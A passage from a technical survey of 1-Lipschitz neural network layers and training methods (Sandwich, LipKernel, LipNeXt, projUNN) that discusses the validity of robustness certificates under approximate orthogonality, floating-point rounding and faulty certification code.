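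Wang and Manchester describe Ψ as a way to shape each unit's activation during training. Ψ does this for tanh, but with ReLU it adds no new functions, because ψ·ReLU(v/ψ + b) = ReLU(v + ψb) and the bias is already trainable. If the activation is the identity, the layer becomes multiplication by 2AᵀB, which can represent every matrix of norm at most 1. For example, with a single channel, A = cos θ and B = sin θ give 2AᵀB = sin 2θ, which covers every number from −1 to 1.

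Wang and Manchester measured how much of the allowed slope different layers use by fitting networks to a one-dimensional square wave. A network fits the wave's jumps best with the steepest slope it can produce. Each network had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. The table gives the largest stretching factor that a search found, as a percentage of the certified bound.

| Certified bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
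|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

In the Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9. The individual AOL and orthogonal layers each reached at least 99% of their own bounds, so nearly all of the looseness in those networks' bounds came from combining layers. But these experiments used ReLU by default, which shrinks gradients between orthogonal layers, so the comparison probably understates how well orthogonal layers perform with MaxMin.

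### Sandwich convolutions

For images, Wang and Manchester use circular padding and apply the Cayley transform separately at each frequency. The layer takes the Fourier transform of the image, multiplies by √2·Ψ⁻¹B at each frequency, and transforms back because the activation has to act on pixels. It then takes the Fourier transform of the activation's output, multiplies by √2·A*Ψ, where A* is the conjugate transpose of A, and transforms back again. The layer therefore needs two pairs of forward and inverse Fourier transforms, one more than an orthogonal Cayley convolution.

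Ψ has one entry per channel and is the same at every position. A 32×32 image has 1,024 frequencies, but the layer needs only 544 matrix inverses. The rest are complex conjugates of these. As with other frequency-domain layers, the equivalent kernel is generally as large as the image.

### State-space layers and ordinary kernels

In 2023, Pauli, Wang, Manchester and Allgöwer used the same kind of inequality to obtain ordinary short kernels for one-dimensional signals. LipKernel extends their method to images.

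The method splits the LipSDP condition into one condition per layer. It limits the weighted quantity zᵀXz rather than the ordinary length of z, where z is the change after a layer and X is a matrix that neighboring layers share. A layer may then stretch some directions if the next layer responds weakly to them. In the small example, X = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] gives zᵀXz = (z₁ − z₂)². The first layer keeps this quantity at or below d², and the last layer's squared output change equals it.

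For a one-dimensional convolution, the method describes the kernel as a machine that remembers its last r inputs. At each step it computes an output from its memory and the new input, then shifts the memory by one place. Let S be the matrix that performs the shift and E the matrix that writes the new input into memory. The layer's condition requires a weighting P of the memory such that, with T = P⁻¹,

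T − STSᵀ − EX⁻¹Eᵀ has only positive eigenvalues,

where X is the weighting of the layer's input. To guarantee this, the method sets the expression equal to GᵀG + εI, where G is a free matrix and ε a small positive number, and solves for T:

T = Σ Sʲ(EX⁻¹Eᵀ + GᵀG + εI)(Sᵀ)ʲ.

In control theory, a sum of this kind is called a controllability Gramian. It has finitely many terms because the memory is empty after r shifts. Given T, a Cayley transform and a Cholesky decomposition produce a kernel that satisfies the full inequality.

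With one channel and a kernel [K₀, K₁], the memory holds a single number. If the input and output both have weight 1, P can be any number between 0 and 1, and the kernel has to satisfy

K₁²/P + K₀²/(1 − P) ≤ 1.

The best choice of P turns this into |K₀| + |K₁| ≤ 1, the exact condition for the convolution to have norm at most 1 on signals of any length. P = 1/2 works for the kernel [1/2, 1/2], but no P works for [1/√2, 1/√2].

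Processing an image requires two memories, one that moves down the rows and one that moves along the columns. The corresponding two-dimensional equation has no solution in general. For a finite kernel, however, one memory does not depend on the other, so Pauli, Wang and colleagues solve for that one first and then for the other. In a 3×3 kernel, two of the three rows are free parameters, and the method computes the third so that the inequality holds. If the free rows are large, the layer passes on a different X that restricts the next layer more.

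After training, the network applies the kernel like any other convolution, with no Fourier transform. The construction allows zero padding, stride, dilation and pooling, and the matrices it uses do not grow with image size. But neighboring layers share X, so replacing one LipKernel layer changes the weights that the next layer computes from its parameters. This makes LipKernel layers less modular than Sandwich layers.

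### Constraints for MaxMin and its relatives

The layers above all require activations with slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes MaxMin. One could write MaxMin in terms of ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that LipSDP then gives a bound of √2 for MaxMin, although the true constant is 1. The gap arises because LipSDP treats the two ReLU units as independent. It therefore allows for a case where x₂ rises by 1 and neither unit responds, so both MaxMin outputs rise by 1 and the change has length √2. This case cannot occur, because the two units receive opposite inputs and at least one of them always responds.

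Their alternative uses two properties of sorting: it never increases distances, and it preserves the sum of the numbers it sorts. Let z be the change in the input of one group of channels and w the change in its output. Then

zᵀTz ≥ wᵀTw, where T = λI + μJ,

J is the matrix of all ones, λ is non-negative and μ can have either sign. The λ part holds because ‖w‖ ≤ ‖z‖, and the μ part is the same on both sides because the entries of z and w have the same sum. This covers MaxMin and GroupSort, which sorts larger groups. The Householder activation either leaves a vector unchanged or reflects it along a unit vector a, so it preserves everything perpendicular to a, and I − aaᵀ replaces J.

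The sum can matter a great deal. Suppose W₀ is the column (1, −1), the activation is MaxMin and W₁ is the row (1, 1). The network adds the larger and smaller of x and −x, so its output always equals the bias. The product of the norms is 2, but choosing T = J proves that the output is constant.

For MaxMin, the new condition has as many unknowns as LipSDP has for ReLU. It bounds the Lipschitz constants of existing networks but does not itself provide a way to build layers. It cannot improve the bound for a network of square orthogonal layers with MaxMin, because the Jacobian of such a network is orthogonal almost everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1.

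### LDLT and deeper residual blocks

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues point out that Wang and Manchester's parameterization cannot handle skip connections. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* addresses this for residual blocks with several inner layers. With two, the block is

h(x) = Ax + Bσ(C₂σ(C₁x + b₁) + b₂),

and it is L-Lipschitz if, for some positive diagonal Λ₁ and Λ₂, the matrix

[[L²I − AᵀA, −C₁ᵀΛ₁, −AᵀB], [−Λ₁C₁, 2Λ₁, −C₂ᵀΛ₂], [−BᵀA, −Λ₂C₂, 2Λ₂ − BᵀB]]

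has no negative eigenvalues. The skip connection adds the corner blocks −AᵀB and −BᵀA, which break the pattern that the Sandwich construction relies on.

The LDLT construction factors this matrix into a lower triangular matrix with identity blocks on its diagonal, a block-diagonal matrix D, and the transpose of the first. The condition then holds if every block of D has only positive eigenvalues. The first two blocks are

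D₁ = L²I − AᵀA and D₂ = 2Λ₁ − Λ₁C₁D₁⁻¹C₁ᵀΛ₁,

and the last one includes the effect of the skip connection. The parameterization limits the weights one block at a time, so that each D stays positive. It uses Cholesky decompositions in place of slower matrix square roots. Apart from degenerate cases, it covers every set of weights that satisfies the semidefinite condition.

The condition is restrictive for ordinary skip connections. If A = I and L = 1, the upper left block is zero. As in the single-layer condition, the blocks beside it must then also be zero, so C₁ = 0 and B = 0, and no trainable correction remains apart from a constant. SLL avoids this because it has a single inner layer, so the two terms fall in the same block and can cancel. A network with more inner layers needs either a weaker skip connection or a bound above 1. The condition therefore excludes some 1-Lipschitz functions,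 such as x − ReLU(ReLU(x)), which equals min(x, 0).

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL in tests on 121 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a collection of mostly small tabular problems. Because the data are tabular, these results are weak evidence of how the construction would perform in convolutional networks.

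## Updating orthogonal weights directly during training

In a parameterization, training adjusts unconstrained parameters, and a fixed map turns them into valid weights. Brau and colleagues point out that this map is part of the network, so training has to evaluate it on every forward pass and differentiate through it on every backward pass. The alternative is to start from an orthogonal weight matrix W and change the optimizer so that every update produces another orthogonal matrix. This avoids differentiating through a Cayley transform or an exponential, but an ordinary optimizer no longer works.

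### The two stages of an update

Orthogonal matrices form a smooth curved set, or manifold. A straight step in any direction leaves the set, as it would leave the surface of a sphere. An update therefore starts with a tangent direction, which runs along the set, and then follows the curve in that direction.

To find the tangent directions, let W move along a path of orthogonal matrices with velocity A. Differentiating WᵀW = I gives WᵀA + AᵀW = 0, so WᵀA is skew-symmetric. The tangent directions at W are therefore the matrices WS with S skew-symmetric. If G is the ordinary gradient of the loss, the closest tangent direction to G is WS with

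S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).

The second stage is a retraction, which maps a step back onto the set. For a step size η, there are three common choices:

- the exponential, W · exp(−ηS);
- the Cayley transform, W(I − ηS/2)(I + ηS/2)⁻¹;
- the polar factor, which is the orthogonal matrix closest to W − ηG.

The first two multiply W by an orthogonal matrix. The third applies LOT's formula to the result of an ordinary gradient step and does not need the tangent projection.

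For a 2×2 example, let W be the identity and suppose that it should send (1, 0) to (0, 1). With half the squared distance as the loss, the gradient is

G = [[1, 0], [−1, 0]], so S = [[0, ½], [−½, 0]].

An ordinary gradient step with η = 0.4 gives [[0.6, 0], [0.4, 1]], which is no longer orthogonal because its singular values are about 1.11 and 0.54. The projection removes the part of G that shrinks the first channel and keeps the part that rotates. A straight step along the tangent then gives [[1, −0.2], [0.2, 1]], which still stretches every vector by 2%, and a hundred such steps would stretch vectors by a factor of seven.

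The retractions all give exact rotations towards the target:

| Retraction | Angle for η = 0.4 | Angle for η = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 11.46° | 1.15° |
| Cayley | 11.42° | 1.15° |
| Polar factor of W − ηG | 14.04° | 1.17° |

For small steps, the choice hardly matters. A single Cayley transform cannot produce the eigenvalue −1, but several in succession can, because two rotations by 90 degrees make one by 180. Small steps still cannot turn a rotation into a reflection, so the determinant of W keeps its initial sign.

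Momentum is a running average of past gradients, but a direction that was tangent at an earlier W is generally not tangent at the current one. The Riemannian optimizers in *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025) therefore project the momentum again before each step. Averaging the matrices S instead avoids this projection, because a sum of skew-symmetric matrices is skew-symmetric.

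### LipNeXt's optimizer

LipNeXt, the convolution-free network of Hu and colleagues, uses the exponential with a version of Adam, a standard optimizer that divides each entry of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. S stays skew-symmetric after this division because entries (i, j) and (j, i) have the same magnitude and so the same divisor.

SOC needs six to twelve terms of the exponential series because it exponentiates the whole parameter, whose norm can reach 2.1. LipNeXt exponentiates only the latest change, A, which is usually small, and chooses the number of terms from A's Frobenius norm. The last column below gives the largest change in a vector's length that one update can cause in exact arithmetic. This follows because the largest rotation angle of a skew-symmetric matrix is at most its Frobenius norm divided by √2.

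| Frobenius norm of A | Series | Largest change in length |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | up to A² | +0.00002% |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | up to A³ | −0.004% |
| 0.25 to 1 | up to A⁴ | −0.08% |
| 1 or more | full exponential | none |

Hu and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment and say each update adds at most five matrix multiplications. They argue that the method suits large models because these need smaller learning rates. However, the Frobenius norm also grows with matrix size. If every off-diagonal entry of a 1,024×1,024 update had size 0.001, the norm would be about 1, and the optimizer would have to compute the full exponential.

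The pseudocode in the LipNeXt paper mistakenly exponentiates an average of the projected gradients WS, while the equation in the text correctly uses S. If W is a rotation by 90 degrees, WS is a multiple of the identity, so its exponential stretches or shrinks every vector instead of rotating it.

Truncation errors accumulate over thousands of updates, so once per epoch (one pass through the training data) LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and replaces W with its polar factor, UVᵀ. The decomposition takes a lot of computation, but it runs rarely.

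LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, which steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to where they were K steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, as with LOT's residual connection, so LipNeXt adds up the K skew-symmetric updates, halves the sum and applies its exponential to the older weight. For example, if the older weight is the identity and the current one is a rotation by 90 degrees, the result is a rotation by 45 degrees.

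The method treats a product of exponentials as the exponential of a sum, which is accurate only for small updates. An error in this approximation changes which orthogonal matrix the optimizer reaches, but the matrix is still orthogonal.

The averaging and the re-orthogonalization each improved results slightly. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was 73.2% with both, 72.4% without the averaging and 72.3% without the re-orthogonalization. The last figure is hard to interpret because the certificate assumes the weights have a norm of 1, and they may have drifted from it without re-orthogonalization.

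### Mixing and shifting channels instead of convolving

This optimizer works on square matrices and cannot update a convolution kernel. Since an orthogonal depthwise kernel can only shift its channel, LipNeXt uses fixed shifts and learns the matrices around them. Each block computes

σ(M Rᵀ 𝒮(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is the image, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, σ is the activation and b is a bias. The operation 𝒮 moves one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. The learned signal p marks each pixel's position. Every step either preserves distances or, in the case of the activation, never increases them.

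Because Rᵀ mixes the channels back, the shifts do not always affect the same channels. Without 𝒮, R and Rᵀ would cancel. Information moves at most one pixel per block, so the area that influences an output grows with depth, as in a stack of 3×3 convolutions.

LipNeXt stores no kernel, but Rᵀ𝒮R is a convolution. Let R₀ be the rows of R whose channels stay in place, and R₁ to R₄ the rows whose channels shift in each of the four directions. The equivalent kernel has R₀ᵀR₀ at the center and the other products RᵢᵀRᵢ at the four neighboring pixels. All five products are symmetric projectors, and they sum to the identity. In one dimension, with two channels and a shift of the second mixed channel, R = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]/√2 gives the block [P, I − P] from the BCOP example. LipNeXt thus trains a restricted family of orthogonal convolutions by updating the factor R.

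The number of shifted channels strongly affects accuracy. With no shifts, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, as expected when a network's blocks cannot combine neighboring pixels. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel removes information about absolute position.

At the end of the network, LipNeXt takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions. This pooling replaces the non-square dense layers of an earlier design. It is 1-Lipschitz because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between the vectors.

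The pooling also helps explain the padding experiment. With circular shifts and no signal p, moving a block's input moves its output by the same amount, and the pooling then discards the location. The learned signal restores it without affecting the Lipschitz constant, since adding a constant does not change distances. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the results followed the same pattern as on CIFAR-10:

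| Padding | Certified robust accuracy with p | Without p |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 44.1% | 43.2% |
| Zero | 43.7% | 43.5% |

Once p supplies the position, circular padding has the advantage of preserving the norm. The differences are below one percentage point, and Hu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across training runs.

### The β-Abs activation

LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its Jacobian is diagonal with entries of 1 or −1 almost everywhere, so it preserves gradient norms.

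With β = 0.5, it is MaxMin in rotated coordinates. Take the pair (1, 3). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

((1 − 3)/√2, (1 + 3)/√2) = (−2, 4)/√2.

Taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1), as MaxMin does. This works for any pair, because the maximum is (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2 and the minimum is (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2. The orthogonal matrices before and after the activation can absorb the rotations, so the two activations should be equally expressive.

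On CIFAR-10, β-Abs with β = 0.5 and MaxMin had nearly equal certified robust accuracies, at 72.9% and 72.7%. The default, β = 0.75, reached 73.2%, and β = 1 reached 72.5%. Unlike MaxMin, β-Abs lets the designer choose how nonlinear the layer is, but the choice made little difference in this test.

### Low-rank updates in projUNN

*projUNN* (Kiani et al., 2022) trains orthogonal weights directly and reduces the computation by approximating the gradient with a matrix of low rank k. For a linear layer, each training example contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, so a batch of 16 examples gives a rank of at most 16. A rank-k step changes an n×n orthogonal matrix only on a small subspace, so the method can compute the new matrix from the eigenvectors of a 2k×2k matrix, in about kn² operations instead of n³.

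One variant, projUNN-D, takes the polar factor of the changed matrix. The other, projUNN-T, projects the gradient onto the tangent directions and uses the matrix exponential. The projUNN paper's abstract swaps the two descriptions. Brau and colleagues write that projUNN skips the tangent projection, which is true only of projUNN-D. Kiani and colleagues found projUNN-T numerically more stable because it needs no matrix inversion.

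For convolutions, projUNN stores and updates a separate unitary matrix at every frequency. It avoids the Cayley layer's matrix inverses, but its filters are as large as the image. The search space is also simpler because the matrices don't have to correspond to a small kernel. Kiani and colleagues prove that unitary convolutions with full-size complex filters form a single connected set, whereas small real orthogonal kernels form many disconnected sets.

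With rank-one updates, a nine-layer ResNet reached 82.1% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 with projUNN-D and 80.8% with projUNN-T. Kiani and colleagues compare these results with published accuracies of 81.7% for Cayley layers and 80.7% for BCOP. The same network without the orthogonality constraint reached 92.3%.

### The missing update for kernels

Brau and colleagues know of no retraction that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz, and in October 2026 they called the problem open. Dividing the kernel by its norm after every step would limit only the norm. The difficulty is keeping all the singular values at 1 without enlarging the kernel.

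Some recent optimizers for orthogonal matrices have been tested on convolutional networks, but making a flattened kernel orthogonal does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution. *An Embarrassingly Simple Way to Optimize Orthogonal Matrices at Scale* (Javaloy and Vergari, 2026) describes an optimizer that updates a matrix with only five matrix products. One of its tests constrains six matrices of size 256×2,304, the shape of a flattened 3×3 kernel with 256 input and output channels. Even when such a matrix is orthogonal, the convolution can have a norm of up to 3.

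The closest attempt at a retraction for kernels comes from Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective*. Muon is an optimizer that orthogonalizes each update before adding it to the weights. For convolutions, their method repeats the step

K ← 1.5K − 0.5 · K ⊛ Kᵀ ⊛ K,

where Kᵀ is the kernel of the transposed convolution, and crops the result to the original kernel size each time. Without cropping, this is Björck iteration on the full convolution and converges to its polar factor, but the kernel keeps growing.

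A single channel shows what the cropping does. Starting from K = [1/2, 1/2], which has norm 1, the first step gives

[−0.0625, 0.5625, 0.5625, −0.0625].

These weights add up to 1, so a constant signal keeps its size. Cropping removes the two negative weights, and the remaining kernel stretches a constant signal by 12.5%. Further steps converge to [0.577, 0.577], which stretches it by 15%. Some kernels of this size, such as [1, 0], are orthogonal, but the iteration never reaches one from this starting point because it keeps the two weights equal.

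This agrees with the theory. Boissin and colleagues prove only that the iterates converge to a point where the orthogonality penalty has zero gradient, provided they stay bounded and the steps are small enough. Their published version also shrinks the kernel slightly at each step to keep its norm down. On random kernels, the average Lipschitz constant was still 1.14 after ten iterations, compared with 1.83 for orthogonalizing the flattened kernel. Forty layers with a constant of 1.14 would have a combined bound of about 189. The method was also meant for gradient updates rather than weights, and adding an orthogonal update to an orthogonal kernel does not generally keep the kernel orthogonal.

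An optimizer could instead update a kernel's factors, as LipNeXt in effect does. BCOP builds its kernels from matrices with orthonormal rows or columns, and a retraction could keep those rows or columns orthonormal without Björck iteration. Training would still require merging the factors and differentiating through the merge at every step, and it could reach only the kernels that BCOP can represent.

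## Certificates when orthogonality is only approximate

Most orthogonal layers are exactly orthogonal only in theory. In practice, a program cuts iterations and series short and rounds every number, so a layer that should have norm 1 may have norm 0.99 or 1.01. If the norm is below 1, the certificate remains valid, although the gradient weakens, but a norm above 1 makes the certified radius too large unless the calculation allows for it.

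### Björck iteration

BCOP and many dense orthogonal layers rely on Björck iteration, which repeats

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step keeps the singular vectors of W and replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2, as LOT's Newton iteration does.

| Steps | From 0.9 | From 0.1 | From 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9855 | 0.150 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.223 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 1.0000 | 0.328 | 0.0034 |
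| 8 | 1.0000 | 0.998 | 0.026 |
| 15 | 1.0000 | 1.000 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1.0000 | 1.000 | 0.9999 |

If a singular value differs from 1 by a small error e, one step reduces the error to about 1.5e². As with LOT, small singular values grow only about 1.5 times per step, and a singular value of exactly 0 stays at 0.

The Björck iteration converges for any singular value σ between 0 and √3, a wider range than the 0 < σ < 1 that Brau and colleagues give. Each step maps σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, which is positive and at most 1 on the wider range, so one step brings the norm to at most 1 and further steps keep it there. The iteration diverges when σ is above √5. Li and colleagues rescale the matrix using 10 power iterations before taking 20 Björck steps. Power iteration can underestimate the norm, but a singular value would exceed √3 only if the estimate were more than 42% too low.

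The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* gives 3 steps in training and about 15 at evaluation as typical. The evaluated network therefore differs somewhat from the trained one, though both are 1-Lipschitz in exact arithmetic.

Singla and Feizi object that errors in BCOP's projectors carry over into its kernel, and that BCOP provides no bound on these errors. The errors do not invalidate the certificate, however. If Björck iteration stops early, P = RRᵀ has eigenvalues λ between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. At each frequency, the block [P, I − P] multiplies each eigenvector of P by λ + (1 − λ)z, where z is a complex number of magnitude 1. This factor is a weighted average of 1 and z, so its magnitude is at most 1. It can be much smaller, and when λ = ½ and z = −1 it is 0, so the block erases that component of the signal.

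Björck iteration is also a form of gradient descent. The penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, has gradient 4W(WᵀW − I), so a gradient step of size 1/8 is exactly one Björck step, as Brau and colleagues point out. The equivalence holds only when the penalty is the whole loss. If training adds the penalty to a classification loss, it trades one off against the other, and the weights can settle at a norm above 1.

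### How errors compound

Small excesses add up, because the certified radius M / (√2 · L) has the product of all the layers' bounds, L, in its denominator:

| Norm of each layer | Loss of radius, 20 layers | Loss of radius, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1.001 | 2% | 10% |
| 1.01 | 18% | 63% |

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 0.22. If every layer had norm 1, its certified radius would be 0.156, which exceeds the usual test radius of 0.141. If the network had 20 layers of norm 1.01, the certified radius would be only 0.127. A program that assumed norm 1 would still count the image as certified at 0.141, even though the bound doesn't prove it.

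The same calculation shows why SOC needs more terms at evaluation. With six terms, its truncation bound of 0.047 would allow each of 20 layers a norm of 1.047 and cut the certified radius by 60%. Each layer actually stretches its input by at most 0.5%, which reduces the loss to about 9%. With twelve terms, even the general bound reduces the radius by less than 0.005% over 20 layers, so the network needs practically no correction.

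### Why power iteration is unsafe

Layers that divide by a spectral norm have to estimate it first. Power iteration starts from a random unit vector v, multiplies it alternately by W and Wᵀ, rescales it to length 1 each time, and returns ‖Wv‖. Since ‖Wv‖ cannot exceed ‖W‖ for any unit vector v, the estimate is too low until the iteration has converged, and dividing by it leaves the layer with a norm above 1.

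Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9 and a starting vector with ten times as much weight in the weaker direction, the estimate of the largest singular value is only 0.942 after ten rounds. Normalizing ten layers by such estimates would overstate the certified radius by a factor of 1.8.

The error is usually smaller in training. Weights change little between updates, so a program can store the vector and do a single round per update, as the technical appendix explains. This is sensible for training, but it does not prove anything about the final weights.

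An error in the norm estimate matters more for a residual layer such as CPL, which divides by the square of the estimate. If the estimate is a fraction r of the true norm, the layer can stretch distances by a factor of 2/r² − 1. An estimate 1% too low allows about 4% stretching per layer, compared with about 1% for an ordinary normalized layer.

### Upper bounds that stay safe

A bound that approaches the norm from above can only make the certified radius too small. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, give one that converges quickly. Starting from G₁ = W, Gram iteration repeats Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ*Gₜ. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. The Frobenius norm of any matrix is at least its spectral norm, and taking the right root undoes the squaring:

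‖W‖ ≤ ‖Gₜ‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)).

For the matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, the two methods compare as follows:

| Estimate | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.901 | 1.345 |
| 2nd | 0.902 | 1.134 |
| 3rd | 0.902 | 1.046 |
| 4th | 0.904 | 1.011 |
| 5th | 0.905 | 1.001 |

In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. For a convolution with circular padding, they apply Gram iteration to the block at each frequency and take the largest result. Repeated squaring would soon overflow, so the program rescales the matrices at every step and undoes the rescaling at the end to keep the bound valid. Gram iteration also multiplies whole matrices together, whereas power iteration only multiplies matrices by vectors.

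AOL's row sums give a safe bound that takes less computation. Singla and Feizi's bound, which is computed from four reshaped versions of the kernel and which SOC uses to limit its series, is also safe. It is exact for 1×1 kernels but loose for larger ones. For random kernels with 64 input and output channels, *Fantastic Four* (2019) reports a bound 1.38 times the true norm at size 2×2 and 1.70 times at 3×3.

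This bound cannot confirm that a 3×3 layer is orthogonal. With m input and m output channels, the squared weights of an orthogonal kernel sum to m. Each of the four reshaped matrices has at most 3m singular values, so its norm is at least 1/√3. The bound is 3 times the smallest of these norms, so it is at least √3, although the layer's true norm is 1. Over 20 such layers, the product of the bounds would be at least 59,049.

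Delattre and colleagues also warn that implementations often compute the four reshaped norms by power iteration, which can underestimate each one. The result is then no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

### What the orthogonality penalty guarantees

One can train an ordinary kernel with a penalty instead of building orthogonality into the layer. For a wide layer, the penalty studied by Achour and colleagues uses inner products between the kernel's filters and shifted copies of those filters. Each filter's inner product with its own unshifted copy should be 1, and all the others should be 0. The penalty, E, is the sum of the squared deviations from these values. It depends only on the kernel, not on the image size.

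But the layer's full matrix K grows with the image, and a small penalty might hide a large error in it. For an n×n output and circular padding, Achour and colleagues prove that

‖KKᵀ − I‖_F² = n² · E.

The Frobenius error therefore grows in proportion to n. A certificate needs the spectral norm, however, and for a wide layer with m output channels, kernel size k and stride s they prove

‖KKᵀ − I‖² ≤ (2⌊(k−1)/s⌋ + 1)² · m · E,

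where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This bound does not contain n, so a penalty that is small enough keeps the layer close to orthogonal on images of every size. Both results require inputs at least 2k − 1 pixels wide. Tall layers have a similar bound.

Achour and colleagues consider a 3×3 layer with 128 input and output channels and stride 2. If training reduces E to 10⁻⁶, the spectral error is at most 0.034 and the layer's norm is at most 1.017. Over 20 such layers, this would cut the certified radius by about 28%.

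The factor m in this bound is unnecessary. At each frequency, the error is a sum of m×m matrices, one per shift, each multiplied by a number of magnitude 1. The squared entries of all these matrices add up to E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared norm of the sum is at most the number of shifts times E. The example has nine shifts, so the spectral error is at most 0.003 and the norm at most 1.0015. The loss over 20 layers falls to about 3%.

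These theorems help only if training makes the penalty small. Achour and colleagues minimized the penalty, with no classification task, for all 44,924 configurations that allow an orthogonal kernel. The resulting layers were almost exactly orthogonal whenever the full matrix was not square. For square matrices, which are common in layers that keep the image size and channel count, only 14% of runs succeeded on average. In a failed run, most singular values were still close to 1, but a certificate depends on the largest one. Achour and colleagues could not explain the failures. In their classification network, they avoided square layers by alternating between C and C + 2 channels.

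For failed kernels, the largest singular value also rose quickly as the image grew. A small image has few frequencies, and the one that the kernel amplifies most may not be among them. A kernel that seems safe on 5×5 images can therefore stretch larger ones.

### Floating-point errors and faulty code

Computers introduce rounding errors even when a layer is exactly orthogonal. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used these errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. Their attacks succeeded on over 50% of random linear classifiers and in up to 15% of attempts against a neural network. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the exact value.

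*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that Lipschitz certificates are not always conservative enough to absorb rounding. A rounded network is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For three ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the usual test radii found no false certificates for the 32-bit networks.

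The outcome changed when Murray altered the weights to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this attack barely affects the scores and leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the fine detail in the units' values. The altered network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept 98.33% accuracy, and 24 of its 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were false. For CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The search is incomplete, so it may have missed other false certificates.

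Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores for every input within the radius. The margin must then cover both the change allowed by the Lipschitz constant and the rounding error. This lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measurements in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of the loss. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks. The theory also covers the absolute value, but not MaxMin, because the activation must act on each number separately.

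Rounding matters more in low-precision training. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt trains stably in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. By a rough estimate, rounding a large random orthogonal matrix to this format raises its norm by about 0.2%, which would reduce the certified radius of a 20-layer network by about 5%. Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

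Bugs in certification code can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for GloRo, a method that estimates a network's Lipschitz constant during training and uses it for certification. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This left the true constant almost unchanged, but the code computed a far smaller one. It reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at radius 1.58, yet Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. The code also certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, and when weights were very small, the computed Lipschitz constant could round to zero.

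Their replacement uses Gram iteration in exact rational arithmetic, and a program verifier has checked its code against a formal definition of robustness. Exact arithmetic is very slow for large networks, so Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the accumulated rounding error. Most code for orthogonal convolutions has no such safeguard. Orthogonium does test its layers' singular values, but its loosest tolerance, 0.005, would allow a loss of almost 10% over 20 layers.

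### Auditing a trained network

An audit measures the finished network instead of trusting the construction.

1. **Save the weights that the deployed network uses**, with the same number of Björck steps or series terms and the same rounding, and convert them to 64-bit numbers.
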